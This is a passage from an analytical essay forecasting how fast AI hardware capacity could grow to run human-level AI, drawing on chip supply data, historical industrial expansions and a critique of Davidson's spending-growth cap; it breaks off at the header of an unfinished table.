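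Large companies are doing something in between. Alphabet's commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, close to one of these tenfold steps, and it did not wait for its earlier orders to arrive. Epoch AI foresaw that companies might not have to wait if they could estimate returns in other ways, such as with tests that better reflect the economic value of AI. Rapid growth in cloud revenue may be another way to estimate them.

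Contracts can also let a company order early and put off part of the decision. Meta agreed to rent its Hyperion data center in Louisiana for four years from 2029, with options to extend the lease to 20 years. 凤凰网科技 adds that Meta has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves before the 20 years are up, so it still bears much of the risk.

Suppliers have more reason to be careful than their customers. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so all the companies that make and assemble the parts for a $100 sale share about $25, and some of them own plants that would stand idle if demand fell. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief, according to Epoch AI. TSMC is investing far more now than it did then, but it still does not rely on customers' forecasts alone and also checks on their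 data centers.

Purchase commitments move some of this risk from suppliers to buyers. Nvidia's commitments for memory alone had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. But if the rough calculation above is right, Nvidia's commitments cover one and a half to two and a half years of its purchases, while a new leading-edge plant takes three to five years to reach full output. So a supplier that starts building a plant today is betting on demand after most of the current commitments have run out.

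It is harder to tell whether makers of memory and turbines are holding back on expansion. Memory makers' gross margins of 86% and GE Vernova's sold-out production lines are what one would expect if suppliers feared a glut and refused to expand, but also if they were expanding as fast as they could and demand had grown faster.

### Whether the money will last

The four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. To spend a trillion dollars in 2027, they would need to spend about $270 billion more than in 2026. Unless their businesses bring in at least $200 billion more cash, they would have to borrow, sell shares or persuade someone else to pay first. Oracle, whose free cash flow turned negative before the others', plans to use financing from suppliers and advance payments from customers,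 as IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) reports.

Shareholders are getting nervous. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after its October results, according to InternetUA, although slower advertising growth was part of the reason. Amazon's shares fell too, as Herrera reports in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (2026). The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the industry's spending may never pay off. Still, Microsoft was the only one of the four companies to lower its 2026 plans in October. It cut them by $5 billion because other firms delivered capacity late.

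A cut in lending could do more damage among smaller buyers. Nvidia's sales to AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises almost tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, or 44% of its data center revenue. Many AI cloud companies have no large, profitable older business to pay for their chips. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which implies about $150 billion to customers. If its customers collapsed, Nvidia could therefore lose money on those commitments as well as sales.

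A pullback by lenders would matter most in the years just before the arrival date. If capacity doubled each year for three years instead of growing 3.4-fold each year, the stock on the arrival date would be about a fifth as large, and the shortfall factor would be about five times higher. In the main example, where new orders eventually produce tenfold growth a year, that would add about eight months to the gap.

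### Switching existing chips to the new AI

Human-level AI can run partly on existing hardware. Operators can load the new model onto chips that have been running older models, and onto chips that developers bought for training and experiments.

Chips that already serve customers are the easiest to switch to human-level AI, and calculations of how many AI workers the world could run normally include them. Switching chips from research and training would add to that capacity. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, so switching that half would double the amount that runs AI. When capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, construction takes about seven months to double it. In Dean's forecast for the fictional company in *AI 2027*, only 19% of the chips are running AI at the end of 2027. Switching the rest would multiply capacity by about five, which would take 16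 months through construction.

Moving the software takes very little time. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the size Dean assumes, occupies about 5 terabytes. Sending it over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection would take less than two minutes, and it fits into the 13.4 terabytes of fast memory in a GB200 rack. Engineers may need days or weeks to adapt the software to other types of chip and test it. Old chips would also run fewer AI workers than an estimate based on their rated speed, because writing text depends mainly on how fast a chip can move data. Epoch AI estimates that the world's memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic speed 3.4-fold, so newer chips tend to be better suited to this work.

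The developer's own plans are probably a bigger obstacle. Switching every research chip to inference would stop experiments and the training of the next model, just when AI researchers could make the best use of the chips. A company in a close race might switch very few. The switch can also happen only once. If it doubles inference capacity, it eliminates a shortfall factor of 2 but only reduces a factor of 1,000 to 500.

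### Signs that capacity is ahead or behind

The evidence from 2026 mostly points to a shortage of inference capacity. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic cut its customers' usage limits at peak hours and rewarded them for off-peak use. It also found that demand for tokens was growing faster than the capacity to supply them. Higher prices for the largest models would be another sign of shortage. If companies had built too much for present demand, chips would sit unused, rents for them would fall, and tenants would try to get out of leases. Developers might also sell their places in the queue for turbines.

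All of these signs compare capacity with demand for current AI. A shortage in 2026 could become a surplus if companies build faster than their customers find uses for AI, and even a surplus could be far too small once an AI can do whole jobs. Forecasting the deployment gap requires an estimate of the shortfall factor, which software can change faster than any hardware order can. Meta expects to make its AI system Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If that gain came entirely from using less computation for the same work, it would be equivalent to almost two years of growth in the world's capacity.

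Construction starts on new chip plants are the earliest hardware indicator of future inference capacity. A plant that starts construction in 2027 will reach full output between 2030 and 2032. For forecasts that place human-level AI around 2030, the number of plants that TSMC and the memory makers start building in the next year or two is a better guide to capacity than the number of data centers that open in 2027.

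## How fast capital-intensive industries have expanded in the past

The main example of the gap formula assumed that new orders would eventually make AI capacity grow tenfold a year. No chipmaker has tried to expand that fast, so current lead times are not enough to tell whether it is possible. Forecasters often handle such questions with a reference class, a group of similar past cases whose outcomes suggest what is likely in a new one. Past expansions show how fast large industries have grown while dealing with real suppliers, permits and mistakes, but not which part of the chip supply chain would delay the next expansion.

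This section covers American production of aircraft, munitions and Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War, British railways in the 1840s, American fiber-optic networks around 2000, French nuclear power and Chinese solar manufacturing.

### Aircraft and ships in the Second World War

American factories built 2,141 military aircraft in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter in a history of the US Army Air Forces. The growth columns give each year's output as a multiple of the year before.

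| Year | Aircraft | Growth | Airframe weight, million pounds | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8 | 24.6 | |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 |

From 1940 to 1944, aircraft output rose 16-fold by number and 45-fold by weight, because the planes became much larger. Factory floor space grew perhaps twelvefold. Most of the remaining growth came from a change in production method. Before the war, skilled mechanics assembled each plane and adjusted the parts as they went. By 1944, assembly lines with precision tools let unskilled workers do much of the job, and monthly output per employee had risen from 21 pounds of airframe in January 1941 to 96 in May 1944. Chipmakers already use mass production, so they cannot make that change again. For them, the growth in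 floor space, about 1.9-fold a year, may be a better guide than the growth in output.

The main obstacle changed during the expansion. Shortages of machine tools delayed almost every major manufacturer at some point between 1940 and 1943. The toolmakers were a small, specialized industry that could not easily expand, much like the makers of lithography machines today. Aluminum was the next serious shortage, lasting until the summer of 1943. Experienced managers and engineers were scarce throughout, because the five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees in 1938 to over 100,000 in 1943.

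Urgency shortened lead times, but not by much. Aircraft designs begun before 1939, excluding the much-delayed B-17 bomber, took about 4.25 years to get from the first drawings to the 500th plane. Later designs took about three years.

Prices fell as wartime production expanded. A B-17 cost $301,221 at the start of the program and $204,370 in 1944. In *GATE*, by contrast, an industry that expands this quickly pays many times the normal price. The wartime prices somewhat understate the cost of expansion, because the government paid for much of the new plant separately, but they are further evidence that the model's default costs are too high.

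Shipbuilding grew even faster from a weaker start. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* describes the industry as having collapsed before the war. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) recounts how sixteen yards then delivered 2,699 Liberty ships in four years, building large sections away from the berths where they assembled the hulls. Yearly deliveries of all merchant ships rose from roughly 1 million tons of carrying capacity in 1941 to 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943.

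Economists often cite these ships as an example of learning by doing. In an earlier version of the paper, Thompson (1997) found that much of the gain in output per worker at one of the largest yards was associated with more equipment per worker and lower quality. Some ships developed fractures serious enough to endanger their crews. A chipmaker has less room to trade quality for output, because a defective chip may not work at all.

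### Railways, fiber, reactors and solar panels

Private investors paid for the British railway boom. About 2,240 miles of line were in service in 1844. In 1845 the government authorized around 3,000 more, roughly as much as in the previous 15 years combined, according to FocusEconomics' *Railway Mania*. Railway investment reached £44 million in 1847, according to The Property Chronicle. At its peak, it equaled 7% of national output and made up half of all investment in the country.

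The network grew more slowly than the spending. It grew about 18% a year from 1844 to 1850, when it had about 6,000 miles of line, less than three times its 1844 length.

British railway shares lost 64% of their value between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Investors had relied on forecasts that underestimated costs and overestimated revenues. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that investors could have seen from reliable figures available at the time that demand would fall short. Construction spending peaked about two years after share prices, because companies were still building the lines that Parliament had approved during the boom. Despite the shareholders' losses, the rail network more than doubled in size.

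The American fiber boom ended in a similar way. Between 1996 and 2001, telecommunications companies laid about 80 million miles of glass fiber, roughly quadrupling the total. Over the same years, new equipment that sent many colors of light through one fiber raised each fiber's capacity about a hundredfold. Internet traffic only doubled about once a year. After the crash, companies used less than 5% of the fiber, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. The unused fiber later gave internet companies cheap capacity for many years.

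Fiber and railway lines last for decades, but *GATE* assumes that computing hardware loses 30% of its capacity every year. At that rate, if an AI boom collapsed five years before human-level AI arrived, only about a sixth of the chips' capacity would remain. The chip plants, buildings and grid connections, which take the longest to build, would still be there.

France expanded nuclear power quickly in peacetime through its state-owned utility, EDF, which borrowed the money and carried the risk. The government decided on a large nuclear program in 1974, but output hardly grew until 1978 because the reactors took years to build. Nuclear output then rose from about 18 terawatt-hours in 1977 to 61 in 1980 and 190 in 1984.

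Chinese solar manufacturers expanded faster, from making about 1 gigawatt of cells in 2007 to 11 in 2010. State banks lent them much of the capital, and European subsidies supported demand. Several large firms failed when prices fell, including Suntech, whose main subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013. The industry grew more slowly between 2011 and 2023, averaging about 1.3-fold a year as annual production rose from roughly 20 to 500 gigawatts.

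### Three ways to count AI chips

Growth in wartime output depends on whether it is measured by number or by weight, and growth in AI chip output also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that Nvidia sold 2.6 times as many AI chips in the third quarter of 2025 as two years earlier (1.6-fold growth per year). The chips' combined power rating was 5.0 times as high (2.2-fold per year), and their combined computing power was 6.9 times as high (2.6-fold per year).

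The number of chips is a poor measure of how much manufacturing has expanded. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number fell by 3% while the chips' total power rating nearly doubled. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which dominated sales by then, each contain two full-size pieces of silicon, while the previous generation had one. Power rating is a better measure because it rises with the amount of silicon, and it also indicates how much electrical equipment the chips will need. By that measure, most of the growth in computing power was physical, since computing power per watt improved only about 1.2-fold a year.

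Chip performance per dollar improves in jumps as new designs arrive. According to Epoch AI, it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell. The improvement has averaged 49% a year since 2023, faster than the 30% used for chips in earlier calculations here. Google's chips went through a similar change in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65% more chips in the third quarter than in the second, with twice the computing power.

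The table compares AI chips with the historical cases. The figures for merchant ships, fiber, nuclear power and solar cells are approximate. Each of the three Nvidia rows is a calendar-year total of Epoch AI's estimates.

| Case | Starting level | Peak yearly growth | Time to a tenfold rise | Peak share of national output | Who bore the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, number | 2,141 in 1939 | 3.2-fold | Just over 2 years | About 8% | US government |
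| US merchant ships, tonnage | 1 million tons in 1941 | 8-fold | Under 2 years | 1% to 2% | US government |
| British railways, miles in service | 2,240 in 1844 | About 1.3-fold | Not reached in the boom | 7% | Private shareholders |
| US fiber, miles laid | 25 million in 1996 | About 1.3-fold on average | Not reached in the boom | Just over 1% | Shareholders and bondholders |
| French nuclear power, output | 18 TWh in 1977 | 1.7-fold | 7 years | Around 1% | State-owned utility |
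| Chinese solar cells, capacity made | 1 GW in 2007 | About 2.6-fold | 3 years | Under 1% | Manufacturers and state banks |
| Nvidia AI chips, number | 770,000 in 2022 | 3.0-fold | Not reached by 2025 | About 2% for AI as a whole | Shareholders and lenders |
| Nvidia AI chips, power rating | 0.32 GW in 2022 | 3.1-fold | 3 years | As above | As above |
| Nvidia AI chips, computing power | 270,000 H100 equivalents in 2022 | 4.1-fold | 2 years | As above | As above |

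The 2% figure is the planned 2026 capital spending of the four largest technology companies as a share of US output, although these companies also build in other countries and not all of the money is for AI.

### Objections to the comparison

American industry had a lot of slack in 1940. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, reports that unemployment fell from 8.1 million that year to 670,000 in 1944. He rejects the idea of a production miracle, since total industrial output rose 45% from 1941 to 1944, not much more than the 38% rise from 1921 to 1924. Munitions output grew much faster than the total because the government paid for new factories and existing ones stopped making civilian goods. War spending rose from under 2% of national output to 40%.

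Car companies built about 43% of the aircraft engines under license. The AI industry has no comparable reserve of outside manufacturing capacity for its scarcest parts. Epoch AI identified chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks of 2025, and AI chips already used more than 90% of that memory.

The wartime growth rates were also partly due to earlier orders. *Workhorse of the Fleet*, a history of the Liberty ship, points out that foreign orders and the defense program had given American industry factories and experience before the country entered the war. This supports the view that anticipatory investment can shorten the deployment gap, but it makes the growth of 1942 a poor estimate of how fast an industry can expand without such preparation.

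Growth rates also depend on the starting figure. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives American output in 1939 as 921 warplanes, while Gropman gives 5,865 aircraft. The sources probably differ on whether to include exports and civilian planes. By 1944, output had grown 105-fold from the lower figure, or 2.5-fold a year, and 16-fold from the higher, or 1.7-fold a year. The highest rates come from the smallest categories. Heavy bomber output, for example, grew more than eightfold in 1942, from 313 the year before.

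People remember the most successful expansions, such as American aircraft production in the Second World War. Other powers in the war wanted aircraft just as badly, but from 1939 to 1944 output grew only 6.3-fold in Japan, 4.8-fold in Germany and 3.3-fold in Britain, and none of the three doubled its output in any single year. They had started from a higher level than the United States, and bombing and shortages held some of them back, but a forecaster who looked only at the American figures would still expect far too much growth.

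Historical examples can also over-represent failures. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) shows that Britain's earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. A third boom in the 1860s was about as large as that of the 1840s in real terms, yet Odlyzko found very little written about it. The 1840s boom is famous partly because it ended in a crash, so it is weak evidence of how often such booms end badly.

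The chip industry also depends on far fewer firms. The American aircraft program had eleven leading manufacturers, and its engine production shows how much bringing in other firms can help. Pratt & Whitney licensed its designs widely, while Wright preferred to build its own branch plants. Wright was ahead until 1941, but Pratt & Whitney and its licensees then outproduced it by a wide margin. Like Wright, TSMC expands by building its own plants. Few other companies could make its most advanced chips under license, and even rich and skilled newcomers take time. Ford, for example, planned an assembly line for bombers from the beginning but started production later than most other manufacturers.

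### The closest match to a tenfold expansion

Most of the high growth rates in the table come from industries that were still tiny, which AI hardware no longer is. By the start of 2026, the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100 equivalents and drew over 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

The best match for today's AI industry is the American aircraft industry from 1942 onwards. Judging by the weight and price of the planes, it accounted for 3% to 4% of national output that year, somewhat more than AI investment does now. Its first surge was already over, and its suppliers were struggling to keep up. From 1942 to 1944, output grew 1.9-fold a year by weight and 1.4-fold by number of planes. At these rates, a tenfold rise takes 3.7 years by weight or 6.6 years by number.

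Growth in wartime aircraft production may overstate how fast chipmaking could expand, because aircraft makers had guaranteed orders and chipmakers don't. It may also understate it, because the government cut its requirements in 1944, and the industry might have grown further if the war had required more aircraft. American war spending as a whole grew at a similar rate, roughly doubling each year from 1939 to 1944 after adjusting for inflation.

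These rates measure physical growth, and computing power would grow faster because chips also improve. Airframe weight is comparable to the chips' power rating, so combining 1.9-fold growth with a 1.2-fold yearly gain in computing power per watt gives about 2.2-fold growth in computing power. Using the number of planes and the performance per chip instead gives 2.3-fold. Fiber and post-2011 Chinese solar grew about 1.3-fold a year in peacetime, which would give only 1.5-fold growth in computing power or slightly more.

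Past cases therefore support growth of about 1.5-fold to 2.3-fold a year in the computing power that factories add, with the upper end requiring something like a war effort. Epoch AI estimates that current growth is above this range, at 2.5-fold a year. It may stay there for some time, since past cases don't set a limit, but none of them suggests that a large industry can speed up to tenfold growth.

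A lack of money might not prevent a tenfold increase in the computing power added each year. If AI investment rose from 2% of US output to the 7% that British railways reached, and performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, yearly additions could grow tenfold in 2.6 years. They would have to grow 2.4-fold a year, just above the historical range. A tenfold rise in spending, however, would bring AI investment to about 20% of national output, a level that only the war effort reached among the cases here.

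The deployment gap depends heavily on how fast capacity grows. In the main example, the gap is 4.4 years if capacity grows tenfold a year once new orders take effect, 6.9 years if it grows 2.3-fold, and 11 years if it grows 1.5-fold. These figures are for fixed software, and rapid software progress could still close the gap before any of the new plants made a difference.

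## Whether a cap on spending growth can stand in for physical limits

A full simulation of AI hardware supply requires knowing how many chip plants, packaging lines and turbines exist, how long new ones take to build, and which will run short first. Few of these numbers are public, and the scarcest part changes from year to year. A cap on spending growth replaces them with a single growth rate, which modelers can at least compare with decades of revenue figures.

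Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses a cap on spending growth to stand in for physical limits. In the model, world spending on AI compute doubles about every three years after investors "wake up" to AI's value.

### How Davidson chose the ceiling

The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that after "wake up", buyers will want more chips than anyone can make. Its cap on spending growth is therefore an estimate of how fast an all-out effort could raise production.

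| Evidence | Yearly growth | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6% to 18% | 5% to 20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14% to 29% | 15% to 30% |
| Munitions output in the Second World War | 20% to 45% | 20% to 30% |
| Time to build a chip plant | 14% to 35% | 10% to 25% |

Davidson considered the first row the least informative and averaged the midpoints of the other three ranges, which gives about 22%. This rate compounds continuously, so it means 25% more chips after a year. Davidson would have been surprised by a true rate below 10% or above 40%. A 40% rate would mean 49% more chips after a year.

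Each row has a weakness. TSMC can hire experts from its rivals, which the industry as a whole cannot do. Many wartime munitions came from refitted factories, but nobody can refit an ordinary factory to make leading-edge chips. The last row assumes that the number of plants can double in the two to five years it takes to build one, as if the staff of every plant could set up another while training newcomers. Davidson thought this assumption aggressive and called all the investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

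Two more limits apply to the level of spending. Spending on compute can reach at most 10% of world output, or about $10 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and one training run can use at most 10% of the world's compute. Together these cap a single run at about 1% of world output. Davidson based the first limit on the 60% of output that goes to wages, since AI that does the work of human brains might earn a similar share, then cut it heavily to allow for other costs. The same passage also mentions 30%, apparently left over from an earlier draft. The simulations usually reach human-level AI before spending hits these limits.

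### Spending since 2022

Davidson put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion in 2022. The table compares growth from that level with Nvidia's sales, which exclude chips from Google and other makers.

| Year | At the 22% ceiling | At 40% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $20 billion | $20 billion | About $20 billion (whole market) |
| 2025 | $39 billion | $66 billion | About $200 billion (Nvidia) |
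| 2026 | $48 billion | $99 billion | About $430 billion (Nvidia) |

The 2025 figure comes from the essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout* and covers all of Nvidia's revenue, including some from other products. The last figure is four times Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which was $107.6 billion. The Primer Desk's *How AI Data Centers Get Built* (2026) gives $89.0 billion for the previous quarter.

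Spending has roughly doubled every year. At the growth rate the cap allows, the same increase would have taken 14 years. Davidson also cited extrapolations in which the AI chip market grew 15-fold by 2030, to about $300 billion. Nvidia alone passed that level about four years early.

These are sales figures, but Davidson's ceiling is about the number of chips. From 2023 to 2025, the number of AI chips Nvidia sold grew 1.6-fold a year and their total power rating grew 2.2-fold, both still faster than the 1.49-fold growth that would have surprised Davidson.

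The cap on spending growth takes effect only after "wake up", which *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes as a discontinuity in the model. Wake up occurs when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which by Davidson's rule of thumb would add about $3 trillion a year to world output. If the revenue of frontier AI companies has kept growing about fourfold a year, it is now around $80 billion.

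Davidson used the size of the AI market to infer that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks in 2023, and the same method would give the same answer today. But market size is a poor guide to whether "wake up" has happened, because the model's 6% test also counts tasks that AI could do but employers have not yet handed over. Today's leading systems may already meet that test if there are enough chips to run them, though nobody has measured the share of tasks they could do. Revenue does not show that "wake up" has happened by the model's own test, but investors are behaving as if it had.

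The ceiling was too low whether or not "wake up" has happened. If it has, spending should have grown by about 25% a year since then under the model. If it hasn't, investment should be growing more slowly now than it will after "wake up".

Davidson had seen a possible reason for this. AI chips were a small part of the semiconductor industry, so their makers could expand by taking over capacity used for other chips. Davidson therefore gave little weight to the AI chip market's own growth, which was about 30% a year. Production across the whole industry has grown slowly. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that shipments of silicon wafers rose by 5.4% in 2025, although this includes wafers for many older kinds of chip.

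Nvidia can expand only so far by taking over TSMC capacity from other customers. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, it uses about 20% of TSMC's capacity. Taking over the rest would multiply its output by at most five, which is two years of growth at 2.2-fold a year. Other companies' AI chips already use some of the remaining capacity, so the real limit is closer.

### A sudden wish for ten times the capacity

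The three common ways to represent slow construction are a growth ceiling, rising adjustment costs and a fixed lead time. To compare them, suppose the world has one unit of AI hardware and buyers suddenly want ten. The example leaves out worn-out chips, better designs and earlier orders, so that only the choice of method matters.

With Davidson's ceiling, capacity grows by 25% a year however much buyers offer, while with adjustment costs, the pace depends on how much they will pay. In this example, buyers will pay up to ten times what the last chip would cost without the rush, and costs follow the default curve in *GATE*. With a fixed lead time of three years, the whole order arrives three years after it is placed.

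| Years after the order | Growth ceiling | Adjustment costs | Fixed lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 10 | 10 |

Under the cap on spending growth, buyers have after five years less than a third of the hardware they wanted, and they need ten and a half years to get all of it. Buyers who face adjustment costs instead get all of it in four years, but pay an average of 4.4 times the price they would pay without rushing.

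If those buyers would pay only three times the unhurried price for the last chip, capacity would grow by 25% a year, as it does under the ceiling. So a ceiling gives the same path as adjustment costs when willingness to pay is fixed. But when the value of AI rises, buyers who face adjustment costs pay more and build faster, while the ceiling does not change.

The ceiling and the lead time also give different delays for small shortfalls. If buyers wanted only 50% more hardware, they would get it in 1.8 years under the ceiling but in three years under the lead time. The two delays are equal when buyers want about 1.9 times present capacity. The ceiling gives a shorter deployment gap below that level and a longer one above it.

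A percentage cap allows some growth from the first day, even when every additional chip requires a plant that nobody has started to build. For the world's stock of AI chips at the start of 2026, 25% growth means almost 4 million more H100 equivalents within a year. Existing plants can supply that many, but only because their owners ordered the machines years ago or make fewer other products, and the cap accounts for neither.

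The fixed lead time is unrealistic in a different way, since no industry could deliver nine times its present capacity on one day. It also rules out early growth from orders already under way. The gap formula used for the main example avoids both problems because capacity grows throughout.

A growth ceiling also cannot represent a sudden jump in the level of spending. Davidson worried about this for chip research budgets, which might more than double soon after "wake up" and then grow at a normal pace. Hardware spending jumped in a similar way in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

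### What more spending buys

Buyers can spend more on chips without getting more of them. Suppose they spend 25% more each year while the price of a chip rises by 15% a year. The number of chips they buy then grows by about 9% a year, or 28% over three years. A model that assumes chip purchases grow as fast as spending would put the three-year increase at 95%.

The industry's figures for 2025 show how far apart the two can be. According to Deloitte, revenue from chips rose by 22% while wafer shipments rose by 5.4%, so the average wafer brought in about 16% more money. Some of this pays for better chips, which is a real gain in computing power. Deloitte expects generative AI chips to bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026, although they number fewer than 20 million in a market of about a trillion. (It calls this 0.2% of the total, but its own figures imply 0.002%.)

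Very little of what buyers spend on AI chips pays for the plants that make them. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that Nvidia's $200 billion of revenue in 2025 required about $6 billion of depreciation on TSMC's plants and equipment, or three cents per dollar. Revenue can therefore rise a long way without a new plant, and buyers could pay for many more plants with a small part of their chip budgets. Asia Times reports that some are already financing wafer plants and reserving turbines years ahead, while suppliers pass their higher costs on to customers. Money spent on plants and turbines adds capacity only after the lead time. Until then, buyers bid against each other for what existing plants can make, and Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of access to the most capable models.

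Davidson's definition partly avoids this problem. In the model, "dollars spent on compute" stands for the number of chips, and the *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that this ignores price increases after "wake up". But two of the four rows of evidence for the ceiling are revenue growth rates. Davidson compared TSMC's revenue growth with its capital spending, which was growing by 35% a year, and concluded that higher prices were probably not the main cause. A new ceiling based on recent sales would need a similar check, because shortages have since pushed up the price of memory in particular.

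### When the ceiling is close enough

A cap works best over periods much longer than one lead time. Suppose that plants take three years to build and that the industry can double its number of plants in each round of construction. Capacity then reaches 2, 4 and 8 times its original level after three, six and nine years. Davidson's cap gives 1.9, 3.7 and 7.2 on the same dates. It is too high by almost a factor of two just before each round is completed, but the error does not grow from one round to the next.

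Three years is a plausible length for a round of expansion in parts of the supply chain. The Primer Desk reports that memory makers need two to three years to add capacity. They are also starting from a low level because they cut capacity during their last slump. A cap based on average past growth would not account for that low starting point.

Even over a long period, a constant percentage cap may allow too much growth if an essential machine is scarce. LongPort, a site for investors, relays a forecast by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that ASML's output of its most advanced lithography machines will rise from about 70 a year to barely 100 by 2030. These machines last for years, so steady deliveries add a similar amount of chipmaking capacity each year, rather than a similar percentage. Under a 22% ceiling, the capacity added each year could nearly triple in five years, while ASML's output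 would grow by less than half under the forecast.

A cap on spending growth is a fair approximation of physical limits in a forecast that covers ten years or more, is measured in chips instead of dollars, and starts when AI already uses most of the capacity it could take from other products. It is a poor approximation for the first two or three years after human-level AI arrives. The number of AI workers that can run in those years depends on the number of chips already on order, which a modeler can estimate from suppliers' construction plans.

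## Whether AI and robots can shorten construction

The lead times for chip plants, power equipment and data centers are based on human engineers, managers and builders doing the work. The first AI workers could take over some of it, even if there were far too few of them to replace people elsewhere. If large-scale substitution needs a billion AI workers and the shortfall factor is 1,000, as in the main example, the chips available on the arrival date can run a million. A tenth of them would be enough to give each of TSMC's nearly 25 construction projects 4,000 AI workers for planning, scheduling and checking.

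How much AI and robots could shorten construction depends on what share of the time goes into work that AI can do, and on how soon robots could do the rest.

### Machines that build machines

Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, makes the most ambitious version of the argument that AI and robots can shorten construction. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to transform physical production in stages. AI first directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and factories. In the interview *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss a last phase of atomically precise manufacturing and a case for doubling times of a week. Atomically precise manufacturing does not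 exist yet, so a forecast of the deployment gap should not depend on it.

A stock of machines that can reproduce itself grows in the same way as savings that earn interest. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the growth rate for an economy in which machines do all the work:

growth = s × q − δ

Here s is the share of output that goes into new machines, q is the yearly output per dollar of machines, and δ is the share of the machines that wears out each year. Suppose the machines are worth $100 billion, q is 0.5, s is 56% and δ is 10%. They produce $50 billion of output in a year, of which $28 billion becomes new machines. After $10 billion of wear, the stock has grown by 18% to $118 billion. At that rate it doubles in 4.2 years.

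| Share reinvested (s) | Output per dollar of machines (q) | Wear (δ) | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 56% | 0.5 | 10% | 18% | 4.2 years |
| 25% | 0.92 | 5% | 18% | 4.2 years |
| 80% | 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 80% | 1.375 | 10% | 100% | 1 year |

Latham-Proença took the 18% figure from an earlier economic model and did not try to estimate q, because credible data were lacking on an economy of robots, data centers and the factories that make them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the growth rate from 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. From these, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which an economy without human workers could expand using 2017 production methods. Its output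 would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, output would double every 20 months.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. Robots would remove the second obstacle, and they seem cheap enough. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labor costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks, and even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change Binder's growth rate.

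Construction delays matter more. If new machines take L years to build, the machines that start work today come from the smaller output of L years ago. With steady, continuous growth at rate g, the formula becomes

g = s × q × e^(−gL) − δ

Suppose that each year, every dollar of machines yields 80 cents of new machines and 10% of the stock wears out. The stock doubles in one year if there is no construction delay, in 1.6 years if construction takes a year, and in 3.1 years if it takes four years, as it does for a new American chip plant. Cutting construction time from four years to 2.8 would shorten the doubling time to 2.5 years.

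Even a yearly doubling would be slower than recent growth in AI hardware. The total power rating of the AI chips Nvidia sold grew 2.2-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, without help from robots. If the hardware for running AI doubled every year and the software stayed the same, a shortfall factor of 1,000 would take ten years to close. But chipmaking can grow faster than the rest of the economy as long as it can use a growing share of the economy's machines, materials and electricity. An industrial explosion would help mainly by expanding those supplies, so that chipmaking could keep growing quickly once it had become a large industry.

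### One chip plant and one power plant

If AI does a share p of a job k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total time is multiplied by

1 − p + p/k

With p = 0.5, work that is ten times as fast reduces the total time to 55% of the original, and infinitely fast work reduces it only to 50%. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can only partly run in parallel.

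The new American chip plant in the earlier example took four years from the decision to build to the first working chips, and 5.5 years to full output. The table divides that time into stages and assumes that AI does its share of each stage five times as fast. The shares are guesses, as is the split between constructing the building and installing the machines.

| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time | Share p | Months without AI | Months with AI |
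|---|---|---|---|---|---|
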